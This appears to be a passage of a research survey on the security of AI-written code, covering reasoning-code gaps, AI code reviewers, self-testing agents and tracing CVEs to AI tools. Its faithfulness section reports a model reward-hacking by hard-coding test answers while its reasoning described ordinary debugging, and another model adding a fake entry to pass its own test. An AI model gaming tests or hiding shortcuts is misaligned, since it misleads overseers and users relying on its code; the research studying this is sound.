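Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between reasoning and code in *Décalage*, which tested four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models worked from public requirements documents and explained each C++ function before writing it. When the prompt asked for secure code, half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check contained no check that the researchers' search could recognise. The share was two thirds with an ordinary prompt.

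One of these functions was supposed to validate a website's HTML. The reasoning described scanning for harmful content and named libraries that could do it. But the code contained only comments and a line that returned "true", so it would have approved any page.

The exact proportions are uncertain, because the search relied on particular words in the reasoning and patterns in the code, and nobody checked by hand how well it matched the reasoning to the code. These models are also far weaker than the ones most developers use. Even so, the reasoning gave some indication of what was in the code. With the secure prompt, 50% of functions had a recognisable check if the reasoning mentioned one, compared with 17% if it didn't.

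Better reasoning can also accompany better code. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models on about 1,300 programming tasks, using examples in which reasoning about possible weaknesses came before the code. On the CWEval benchmark, the share of QwQ 32B's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2%, with no request for security in the prompt. The model's reasoning also covered security in nearly every case. But the examples contained both reasoning and code, so the model may have learned to write safer code directly, with its reasoning improving alongside.

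Han and colleagues provide more direct evidence that text in the reasoning can change the code. Their system scans a draft while the model is still reasoning and inserts a warning if it finds a likely flaw. They tested it with two models on tasks where the models had written vulnerable code. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from under 15% to between 73% and 98%. This shows that the models used the warnings, which named the flaw and suggested a repair, but they would not necessarily have used their own remarks in the same way. Qwen evidently didn't use its remark about # and ?.

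### Reasoning that hides a shortcut

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tested whether reasoning reveals the real basis of a coding decision. They call reasoning faithful if it meets three conditions, where P is the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer:

1. The reasoning largely determines the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
2. It includes everything in the prompt that affects the answer. Once the reasoning is known, the prompt provides almost no further information, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
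3. The model uses the reasoning, so changing C changes A.

The second condition fails if a model uses something from the prompt in its answer but leaves it out of its reasoning. To make this possible, the researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to repair faulty programs, putting the tests in the prompt and rewarding the model for passing them. The model could pass by repairing the program or by writing a lookup table that returned the expected answer for each test input.

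The model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of a hidden set, and lookup tables became common in its code. Its reasoning almost never mentioned them. In one task, the program had to determine whether one grid of symbols appeared inside another, and the prompt included an instruction not to store the test inputs in a table. In its reasoning, the model complained that the code didn't handle empty lists, but it then answered with a table of all eight test inputs.

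A reviewer could easily have spotted that table in the code. The reasoning was misleading because it described ordinary debugging, which had little to do with how the program passed its tests.

The researchers then kept the rewards the same but changed how the model learned from them. In the most reliable version, only the network activity belonging to the written reasoning could directly change the weights. The model still wrote lookup tables, but now it usually wrote them in its reasoning first, where a monitor could find them. Jia and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

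This makes one kind of deception easier to detect, but it may not help much with missing security checks. The model has to construct a lookup table, so the table can show up in its reasoning. If the model leaves out a permission check because it never considered one, even perfectly faithful reasoning would contain nothing about the check.

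## AI reviewers that find and explain flaws

A separate reviewer might detect that the model writing the code left out a security check. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer AI agents that review a proposed change before developers merge it into the main copy of the code. A useful reviewer has to explain what is wrong as well as where. If the explanation is mistaken, the developer may repair the wrong thing or dismiss the warning.

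*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes. Nearly all of these changes had introduced a vulnerability into widely used software, such as the browser Firefox or the encryption library OpenSSL.

### Rebuilding the change that introduced a flaw

Public security records usually identify the change that repaired a flaw, not the one that introduced it. Many earlier tests therefore created flawed code by undoing the repair. This makes an unrealistic test, because the change then centres on the very code that needed repairing. Yang and colleagues looked for the original change instead:

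1. They collected public records of flaws that nine C, C++ and Rust projects had fixed between January 2025 and June 2026.
2. An AI agent wrote a reference explanation of each flaw, then searched backwards through the project's history for the change that introduced it.
3. The researchers built the program as it was just before that change, just after it, and with the later repair added.
4. They ran the same attack input on all three versions. The case passed if the flaw appeared only in the middle one.

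The last step is important because automatic searches often pick the wrong change. Automatic checks passed 217 cases, and people decided the other 48. Seven of those were failed repairs, including a change to the database SQLite that checked for 30 bytes of data where the program needed 46.

Each reviewer received the lines the change added and removed, the developer's commit message and the project's full source code. It could open and search any file for up to an hour. It had no description of the flaw, no project history and no web access.

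### What counted as a catch

A reviewer could report any number of problems. It counted as catching the flaw only if at least one finding explained what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition this breaks; naming the right line was not enough.

For example, one change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, altered how a function numbers the tables it works on. Code that the change didn't touch still used the old numbering, so the function could open the wrong table. A finding counted only if it connected the two numbering systems, so a general warning that the number might be too large was not enough.

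Claude Opus 5.5 judged the findings. Before assessing a report, it had to write down three to six conditions that a correct explanation of the flaw must meet. Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers, so the researchers repeated the judging with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two judges agreed on 96.9% of the reports that contained any findings, and switching judges changed Opus 5.5's total by only one catch.

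| Reviewer | Flaws caught | Findings per flawed change | Repaired changes with any finding | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | 92.5% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | 82.6% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | 97.4% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | 85.3% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | 92.8% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | 59.6% | $0.74 |
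| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | 63.4% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | 75.8% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four models are not statistically significant. On average, the models caught 73.1% of memory errors but only 51.5% of logic errors, which are probably more like a missing permission check than memory errors are. They also did worse on flaws that involved more files, catching 69.6% of those a reader could understand from one file and 38.5% of those that involved five or more.

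Some models may have seen the answers in training. Grok 4.6 and Opus 5.5 learned from data up to June 2026, when all the repairs were already public. The researchers could test five models on flaws fixed after the models' training data ended, and the results did not clearly differ between older and newer flaws.

### The right file and the wrong explanation

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it incorrectly. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program would later free and might then use again. All eight models reported something in that file, but four said that the program never freed the memory, and the three GPT models described a logic error. A developer who believed those four models would have made sure that the program freed the memory, which doesn't fix a pointer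 to memory that has already been freed.

The standard may sometimes be too strict. In its report on the curl change, GLM 5.3 described the pointer as leading into memory belonging to the connection, but classified this as a leak and only a potential danger. Sonnet 4.6 accepted the report and Opus 5.5 rejected it. A careful developer could probably have found the flaw from GLM 5.3's description.

Tools built for security reviews had mixed results. OpenAI's Codex Security reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's catch rate from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness, a program that directs the model through a review, raised Opus 5.5's rate from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed. It also produced 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5 and cost about ten times as much.

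### Why the false-alarm rate is unknown

The reviewers also examined a repaired version of every change, and the judge never found that a reviewer had caught the original flaw there. This result doesn't show whether the reviewers raised false alarms, because a catch required both a correct description of the flaw and its presence in the code. Even a reviewer that wrongly reported the old flaw in the repaired version would have received a "no".

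The reviewers reported flaws in 60% to 97% of the repaired changes. Some of these findings may be real, since the code may have flaws other than the one repaired, so the figures are only an upper limit on how often a repaired change drew a false alarm. Some evidence suggests that correct findings depend on the flaw itself. When a reviewer's only finding on the flawed version was correct, the reviewer reported nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time, compared with 16% when that finding was wrong.

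For the flawed changes, Opus 5.5 produced about 690 findings for a person to read, and it caught 196 flaws. Its first finding identified the flaw in about half of these changes. The proportion of useful findings would probably be lower in ordinary work, because most changes don't introduce a vulnerability.

### Grading the explanations

In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) assessed how correct and complete models' explanations were. They gave four cheaper models functions with known vulnerabilities and asked each model for an explanation followed by a verdict. One practitioner then graded 986 explanations from 0 to 2 on each quality. For full marks on correctness, an explanation had to identify the flaw's type, location and cause correctly. Full marks on completeness also required a way to attack or repair the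 flaw.

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.94 over both grades, Gemini 3 Flash 1.88, GPT-5 Mini 1.85 and GPT-4.1 Mini 1.84. Haiku received full marks on both in 93.6% of cases.

These averages may cover only the flaws that the models found. The paper says that the practitioner graded "detected vulnerabilities", but also that the sample came from all the functions analysed. If only detected flaws were graded, we could learn little from the averages about missed ones, and GPT-4.1 Mini missed 24% of the vulnerable functions.

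The paper's figures show that the graded sample included some misses. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 56 of the 77 Python functions as vulnerable, but the practitioner graded 63 of its Python explanations, so at least seven were for functions it had called safe. If 24% of the model's 251 graded explanations had been misses and each had scored 0 for correctness, there would have been about 60 zeros, but there were only 17. Either the sample contained unusually few misses or some explanations scored above 0 despite a wrong verdict. A high average therefore doesn't show that a model would find and explain nearly every flaw.

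The study can't measure false alarms either, because every function was vulnerable. A model could have had a perfect detection score by calling every function vulnerable without identifying the flaw. The grades for correctness are better evidence than the detection scores, because such a model would not have had good grades. But the flaws were all public, so the models may have been trained on descriptions of them.

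Explaining a flaw in a single function is also easier than finding one in a large project, and extra code can reduce detection. When Lira and colleagues added the functions that the vulnerable function calls, GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate on the same cases fell from 74% to 54%. The extra code made no significant difference for Haiku or Gemini.

### When explanations were coloured lines

Before language models could write useful explanations, researchers often used neural networks that gave only a probability that a function was vulnerable. A separate method then highlighted the lines that had contributed most to this prediction. In *Hunting for Truth* (2023), Ganz, Rall and colleagues tested how relevant the highlighted lines were to the flaw.

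One example is a function in the library Libxml2 that joins two pieces of text. If the text is long enough, its recorded length becomes negative, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Three methods for explaining the same network's verdict highlighted different lines. One marked a line near the crash, another marked the line that stores the length and an irrelevant one, and the third marked lines in a separate function that counts characters. The eventual repair added a check for negative lengths, which no method could have highlighted because the original code didn't contain it.

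For a systematic test, the researchers steered a fuzzer towards the ten most strongly highlighted lines in each function, then replayed each resulting crash to see which of those lines the program had run. GNNExplainer scored highest on this measure, at 15.5%. The other methods scored between 9.3% and 11.1%, and lines chosen at random from the vulnerable functions scored 8.2%. The test covers only flaws that a fuzzer can find, so it doesn't show how well highlighting works for a missing permission check.

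Ganz and colleagues also criticised the usual way of judging these methods, which was to delete the highlighted lines and see whether the network's prediction changed. This tests whether the explanation is faithful to the network, but the network may be relying on the wrong features. In their analogy, a program that distinguishes boats from cars might only detect water. An explanation that highlighted the water would be faithful to the program but wouldn't show where the boat is.

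Language models can give written reasons for their verdicts, but Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ullah and colleagues in which models sometimes reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning. They also cite Risse and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that labelling single functions as safe or vulnerable makes little sense because the answer usually depends on the code that calls them. Yang's benchmark avoids both problems by grading the reviewers' diagnoses and giving reviewers the whole project.

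### A model that tests its own code

Reviewing can also start before the code is finished. The system that produced the safe header function described earlier, which Al Mamun and Uddin published in October 2026, has a model check its own work in four steps:

1. A helper model searches the CWE catalogue for the five weaknesses most relevant to the task.
2. The main model writes a functional test and a security test before any code exists.
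3. It writes the code with the list of weaknesses in front of it, but without seeing the tests.
4. If a test fails, the model receives the error and proposes a repair. The system keeps the repair only if it passes a test that the old version failed and still passes everything that the old version passed.

The researchers compared this system with simpler methods on CWEval. The flawed shares below can be calculated from their scores.

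| Method | Four open-weight models: working and secure | Flawed share of working code | Claude Sonnet 5.5: working and secure | Flawed share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 51.7% | 29% | 81.2% | 4% |
| Review by a second agent | 59.1% | 25% | 87.9% | 2% |
| Request with a list of likely weaknesses | 61.9% | 11% | 86.6% | 3% |
| Full system | 71.6% | 10% | 92.1% | 1% |

Even with a plain request, Sonnet 5.5 did well, with a functionality-security gap of only 3.5 points. The newest flagships in Santos de Moura's study, which didn't include Claude, had gaps of 13 to 28 points. The difference is large, although the two studies used different settings and CWEval's tasks may have been in Sonnet 5.5's training data.

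For the open-weight models, information about likely weaknesses seems to have improved security more than self-testing did. Removing the repair step lowered the system's score only slightly, from 66.2% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Coder and from 92.1% to 89.4% for Sonnet 5.5. Across all five models, the system kept 291 repairs. In CWEval's own tests, 71 of these turned a failing program into one that was both working and secure, while 11 did the reverse. Of those 71 programs, 66 had not worked before, so the repairs mostly fixed ordinary bugs.

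When a model writes its own tests, a mistaken test can lead it to break correct code, as happened in one of the harmful repairs. The task was to return a list of a folder's contents. The model's first version was correct and secure, but its test wrongly expected the list to include the folder's own name. To pass the test, the model added a fake entry with that name.

Al Mamun and Uddin don't report how much money or time the system takes, but they limit the number of requests. For five programs, the system can make up to 17 requests to the main model and four to the helper, compared with five for plain prompting.

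### If AI finds the flaws, why explain them?

Someone who can find and fix nearly every flaw may not need to know why a model wrote it. If an AI reviewer had spotted the missing address check that Cloudflare's experts overlooked, Cloudflare could have added the check without learning why Claude left it out.

AI reviewers are already cheap enough that using them to find and explain flaws is plausible. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 together caught 89.8% of the flaws in Yang's benchmark, for about nine dollars per change. AI reviewers are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Sol caught 54 more flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol with the same tools and settings. For many memory errors, a developer can confirm a finding by running an input that crashes the program, even if the reviewer's explanation is poor.

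People are also disclosing far more vulnerabilities. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). New CVEs rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of the others.

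The monthly totals include flaws found by any method, so they don't show how much of the increase is due to AI. The number of AI discoveries is hard to know because CVE records have no standard label for them, and cloud companies often repair flaws without requesting a CVE. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk, compared with 69% of the others. Most of that difference is in the medium category, and only about 3% of either group rated higher than medium. Google's researchers think the flaws AI finds are more serious largely because people direct it at sensitive systems.

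Attackers can use these discoveries too. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Such cases are still uncommon. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that one researcher thought AI was, for now, helping people more with finding vulnerabilities than with exploiting them.

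This is a good argument for repairing a flaw without waiting for a full explanation, but a much weaker one for trusting the remaining code.

### How many flaws are left?

The number of flaws found doesn't show how many remain. Disclosures could double because reviewers are close to finding every flaw, or because there were always far more than anyone had noticed.

One standard way to estimate an unknown total is to compare two searches. If one search finds a flaws, another finds b, and c flaws appear in both, the estimated total is

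ab / c.

The second search found a fraction c/a of the flaws the first had found, so it presumably found about the same fraction of all flaws. This estimate is valid only if the searches are independent, meaning that the flaws one search misses are no harder than average for the other to find.

Capture-recapture underestimates the total number of flaws when reviewers tend to miss the same ones, as they did in Yang's benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 148 flaws and GPT-6 Sol caught 202, with 144 in common. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of about 208. Together the models had caught 206, so a developer who trusted the estimate would think that only two flaws were left, when there were 59.

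These are two models from one company, but the problem extends to all eight reviewers, which all missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would be the product of their individual miss rates, about 0.0002, and even one such case among the 265 would be unlikely.

Yang and colleagues can't determine why. Some flaws may be harder, the models may have learned from similar data, or the judge may have been wrong about the same cases. Opus 5.5 caught six of the 23 when it used the Defending Code harness, so current models can catch at least a few of them. Its reports on those six contained between 14 and 32 findings each.

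The benchmark also can't include flaws that no person or AI system has found yet.

### Do writers and reviewers share blind spots?

The fact that different reviewers miss the same flaws doesn't show that a model overlooks the same flaws when it reviews code as when it writes it. Researchers could test this directly by asking several models to write code, then asking each to review its own code and the other models' code. If a model overlooked the same flaws in both roles, it would miss more of the flaws in its own code than the other reviewers did. Neither Yang's team nor Al Mamun and Uddin ran this experiment.

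The closest evidence comes from Al Mamun and Uddin, who tested review by a second agent that apparently ran the same model as the agent that wrote the code. For the open-weight models, this review reduced the share of working code with flaws only from 29% to 25%, whereas a list of likely weaknesses reduced it to 11%. We would expect such a small improvement from review if the reviewer overlooked the same flaws as the writer. But the reviewer was asked to judge the code's quality against the task, which didn't mention security, so it may not have been looking for security flaws.

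A test of the coding agent Claude Code suggests that instructions explain at least part of the problem. When Al Mamun and Uddin asked it to check that its code worked, it wrote insecure code in all five attempts on six of 48 tasks. When they also asked for secure code, it produced a program that was both working and secure at least once on all but four tasks. More attempts with the original request would probably have done little for the six tasks, but asking for secure code helped with some of them.

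The models in *Broken by Default* caught most of the flaws in their own code, but without a comparison with other reviewers, we can't tell whether the flaws they missed were blind spots of those models or just hard to find. Using a reviewer from a different company might be a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't eliminate shared misses, since the eight models that missed the same 23 flaws came from five companies.

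## Tracing a published vulnerability back to an AI tool

Some flaws get past every reviewer and become public only after the software is in use. The code may be months or years old by then, but its history can still show whether an AI tool wrote it. *Vibe Security Radar*, from the software security laboratory SSLab at the Georgia Institute of Technology, searches for this evidence. Its public list covers vulnerabilities disclosed since May 2025 that SSLab's researchers attribute to AI coding tools. The latest published total is 78, as of 24 March 2026.

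### From the advisory to the tool

The Radar starts from a security advisory, a public notice that describes a vulnerability, and works backwards. The method on the Vibe Security Radar website amounts to five steps:

1. Collect advisories from public databases.
2. Find the commit that fixed each flaw.
3. Use Git to find the earlier commits that last changed the repaired lines.
4. Check those commits for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, a bot's email address or a standard phrase in the commit message.
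5. Have a language model work out the cause of the flaw from the fix, then judge whether the AI-signed commit introduced it.

One entry concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can use through chat services. On one service, OpenClaw was supposed to accept instructions only from people on an approved list. But it also compared the list with each sender's display name, which users can change, so a stranger could get past the check by setting their display name to an approved person's ID. The Radar links this flaw to Claude Code and names GPT-5.4 as the model that verified the link.

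The Radar had scanned 46,831 advisories by late March, but only about 11,200 of them (24%) came with a fix that it could trace. The 78 cases are 0.7% of those traceable advisories. Flaws in closed-source software are missing because outsiders can't see the commits.

An advisory can also describe a flaw that doesn't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, August 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs had still reached the US government's vulnerability database. The Radar would probably drop most such CVEs at the second step, because a nonexistent flaw seldom has a fix.

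Georgia Tech SSLab's public code repository describes a first screening with a precision of about 80%. In the last step, an AI agent that can search the affected project's history judges whether AI-written code helped cause the vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* makes a stronger claim, calling the flaws "the direct result of AI-generated code".

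### What the monthly counts measure

The Radar's researchers counted six new cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, an article published that April, reports that they had found only about 18 in 2025. The March count is incomplete because it dates from 20 March, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*.

Several things besides worse code could have contributed to this steep rise. Disclosures rose in general. GitHub's database never gained more than 422 reviewed advisories in a month in 2025, but it gained at least 1,366 in March 2026. Developers were also using AI for more of their code. And a single project can greatly affect the total. OpenClaw accounted for about 20 of the first 74 cases and five of the ten most recent entries in late March.

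The true number is almost certainly higher than the Radar's. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told Infosecurity Magazine that it was probably five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and whose developers relied heavily on AI. They had removed most of the signatures, so the Radar could confirm only about 20.

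If AI had caused all 300 of those flaws, the Radar would have missed 14 of every 15 in that project. But OpenClaw is an extreme case, and nobody knows how many of its flaws came from code that people wrote. The range of 400 to 700 is an informed guess.

Zhao also warned The Register against reading the low total as good news. Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 public vulnerabilities, its code would have to be far safer than human code. Zhao didn't find that credible and attributed the low total to "detection blind spots."

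He is right that the total doesn't show that AI code is safe, but blind spots are only one possible explanation. Flaws often go unnoticed for years, so many of those disclosed in early 2026 must be older than Claude Code. Much AI-written code also goes into small personal projects that nobody checks for vulnerabilities. Even a perfect detector would therefore trace a smaller share of disclosed flaws than of new commits to AI.

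### Why the counts can't rank tools

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March. GitHub Copilot had four, Devin two, and Cursor and a tool called Aether one each. It would be a mistake to conclude that Claude Code writes the least secure code. The expected count for a tool is

N × v × s,

where N is the number of commits it contributes to, v is the share of these that introduce a flaw someone later discloses, and s is the share of such flaws that the Radar can trace to the tool. Only v says anything about security. A tool with 100 disclosed flaws and a signature on 90% of them would appear 90 times, while one with 300 flaws and a signature on 5% would appear 15 times.

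The share s varies enormously between tools. Zhao says that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", whereas Copilot's inline suggestions, which a developer accepts while typing, leave none. But Claude Code leaves its signature only by default. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that users can replace it with any text, and that Cursor's users can turn theirs off. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases, so even one tool's counts may not be comparable from month to month.

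In a census of more than 180 million code repositories, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. Searching only for its bot account, the method they say most adoption studies use, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Most of the others had a co-author line or a standard phrase in the commit message. The Radar checks for those too, so it doesn't miss such a large share, but even the count of 850,157 is a lower bound.

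They also compared their results with an existing collection of pull requests by AI agents. The last column of the table adds the Radar's cases for March.

| Tool | Pull requests | Commits | Radar cases, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 | 4 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 | 1 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 | 27 |

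Codex opened by far the most pull requests but hardly appears among the commits. Its work usually reaches a project through a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and can erase the agent's signature. The Radar tries to recover the original commits from GitHub's records. Even so, the absence of vulnerabilities traced to Codex is poor evidence that its code is secure.

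In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied the commits that fix flaws instead of the ones that introduce them. Among 35,774 reviewed advisories, they found 448 that cite a commit crediting an AI tool. Claude appeared in 306 of these, or 68%, followed by Copilot with 57 and Cursor with 42. This doesn't show that Claude is the best at repairing flaws, just as the Radar's list doesn't show that Claude Code is the most dangerous tool. A simpler explanation for both results is that many people use it and it adds its name to commits. Segal and colleagues warn that their counts don't represent market share.

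Signatures can also produce false matches. Segal's team discarded 29 advisories because the supposed AI co-author was a person named Devin.

In the census, when a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous commit to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as expected from its share of the project's commits. This indirect evidence seems reassuring, but it covers bugs of every kind, not just vulnerabilities, and leaves out bugs that an AI tool fixed or that nobody has noticed yet.

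### Guessing the author from style

Since signatures are easy to remove, SSLab plans to identify AI code without them. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that such code "has a recognizable feel to it" and that his team was training models to detect this.

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports an F1 score of 97.2% for a classifier that identifies which of five AI tools wrote a pull request. That score mostly reflects performance on Codex, because it weights each tool by its number of pull requests and 65% of them came from Codex. Weighting the five tools equally lowers the score to about 89%. The classifier recognised only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

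Every pull request in the test came from an AI tool. Ghaleb suggests that project maintainers could use the classifier to flag likely AI contributions, but it can only choose among five AI tools, so it would attribute a person's work to one of them too.

Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on the harder task of telling whether AI or a person had made a commit. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the signatures and tested the detectors on projects absent from the training data. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, but with only 5.9% of the test commits coming from AI agents, 33.2% of its warnings were correct. Out of 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, it would flag about 88, of which about 29 would be by agents.

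Some of the detector's apparent false alarms may have been correct. The researchers counted every commit without an AI signature as human, so if the detector caught an unsigned AI commit, it would have counted as a false alarm. The real precision could therefore be higher, but nobody can tell how much higher without a better record of which commits were written by AI.

The detectors also relied mostly on how agents describe their work. In a typical project, the median commit message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. When the detectors used only the code, the AUC fell to 0.716. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size and message length, even the best detector reached an AUC of only 0.600. A developer could avoid most of this detection by writing shorter commit messages.

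Commits from new tools are also hard to detect. The detector that had done best overall could barely distinguish Claude Code's commits from human ones when its training data contained none of them, with an AUC of 0.524. A simpler detector based mainly on commit message length and the size of the change did better, at 0.702.

These scores may be good enough to choose commits for a closer look, but not to accuse anyone. Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute in which the maintainer of a media player rejected an unsigned contribution of 8,770 lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion. The available evidence doesn't show who was right.

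### Which commit introduced the flaw?

Even if every AI tool marked the commits it contributed to, investigators would still have to find the commit that introduced the vulnerability. The usual method dates from 2005 and is called SZZ after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It takes the lines that a fix deleted or changed and uses Git to find the commit that last modified them before the fix. This assumes that those lines caused the vulnerability.

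That assumption fails when the flaw is a missing check. If someone repairs the lookup described earlier by adding a condition on the owner as a new line, the fix deletes nothing, so SZZ has no line to trace. If the fix changes an existing line instead, SZZ may identify the wrong commit. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, where the fix added one condition to an existing `if` statement. Git recorded this as deleting the old statement and inserting a longer one, so SZZ identified the commit that wrote the old statement rather than the one that introduced the flaw.

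AI agents are much better than earlier methods at finding the commit that introduced a bug. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, gave an agent the fix, its commit message and the history of every file the fix changed. On a sample of Linux bugs, the agent had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method and 0.54 for the original SZZ method. The agent usually picked out a short piece of text, such as a function's name, and searched the old commits for it. In one case, SZZ could not trace the bug because the fix only added lines, three of them, to check for a null pointer. The agent searched for the function named in the commit message and found the commit that had created that function.

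In a test on 100 recent fixes, the agent identified the right commit for 87. It could not have avoided four of the 13 failures, because the bug had started in a file that the fix didn't touch. In three others, it found the right piece of code but chose a commit that had changed it later.

An investigator may get worse results than these. The correct answers came from labels that Linux developers had added to their fixes, so the test included only bugs whose origin a developer could identify. It also covered bugs in general, not just vulnerabilities. *AgentSZZ* (2026) reports that a similar agent found up to 60% more of the introducing commits in "ghost" cases, where the older methods often have no lines to trace. The agent's most common mistake was choosing the wrong commit from several plausible ones.

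Sometimes there is no single right answer to who introduced a vulnerability. Suppose a developer writes the lookup without an owner condition for a program with only one user, where the omission is harmless. A year later, an AI agent adds accounts for other users and doesn't change the lookup. Tracing the repaired query leads to the developer, although the program was safe until the agent's change. If the agent had written the lookup and a person had added the accounts, the same method would attribute the vulnerability to the AI.

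Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark by attacking old versions of the program, but that method requires a working attack and an old version that still runs. The Radar traces lines instead, so it may fail to trace a disproportionate number of flaws caused by missing checks. It does find some, including another OpenClaw flaw, in which the program didn't check where a file link led before writing to it.

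### From the commit to the training data

A successful trace shows which tool wrote the vulnerable code but not why the tool produced the flaw. The model may have learned it from its training data. Zhao argues that when millions of developers use the same models, the same bugs will appear in many projects. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports some evidence for this from more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. Using a detector of AI-written code, it found nearly identical insecure patterns in unrelated projects and attributes them to shared models.

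That is plausible, but people also copy code from the same tutorials and documentation. A mistake in a popular tutorial could appear in human code, in a model's training data and in the model's output. The detector may also have been wrong about who wrote some of the code.

To go further, investigators need the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches it for passages that match a model's output word for word. This works with the OLMo models because the Allen Institute for AI, which makes them, has published their training data, but the companies behind most popular coding tools have not published theirs. A match also shows only that the model could have learned the code from that passage, and searching for matching text is of little use when the flaw is a missing check.

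Influence functions can deal with omissions, at least in principle. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training example z had counted slightly more. For a missing check, let f be the log-probability that the model gives to the code without the check, minus the log-probability of the code with it. The influence of z is approximately

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, L(z, θ) is its error on the example, ∇ gives the rate of change with respect to each weight, and H is a table of second derivatives of the total training error. The part −H⁻¹∇L estimates how extra weight on z would shift the model, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in its preference for the unsafe code. A positive result means that the example made the omission more likely.

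For a large model, H is far too big to calculate exactly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the influence on a typical output was spread over many training passages. A common flaw might therefore come from thousands of examples that each contributed a little. Betley and colleagues could connect insecure code to particular training examples only because they had chosen the examples themselves.

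The source of a vulnerability may also be in the project's own files rather than the training data. A coding agent reads the project before it adds anything, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that an existing vulnerability can serve as a template for new ones. An investigator could find such a template much more easily than a source in the training data.

### Labels that survive

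Better records would remove much of this guesswork. Horikawa and colleagues want the makers of coding agents to record authorship when a commit is created, because no detector can restore a removed signature. Khosravani and Mockus call for a standard label, similar to the "Signed-off-by" line that many open-source contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit their code.

The Linux kernel project's guidelines ask contributors who used AI to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. They forbid AI agents from adding "Signed-off-by", so a person has to take responsibility for every contribution.

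A label like this would make the Radar's fourth step more reliable, and the model version would let researchers compare generations of a tool. But it covers a whole commit, not individual lines, and gives much less information than the prompts Cloudflare recorded or the full transcripts Leith used. It also depends on developers being honest, because anyone can write anything in a commit message. Projects that squash their commits would have to carry the labels over.

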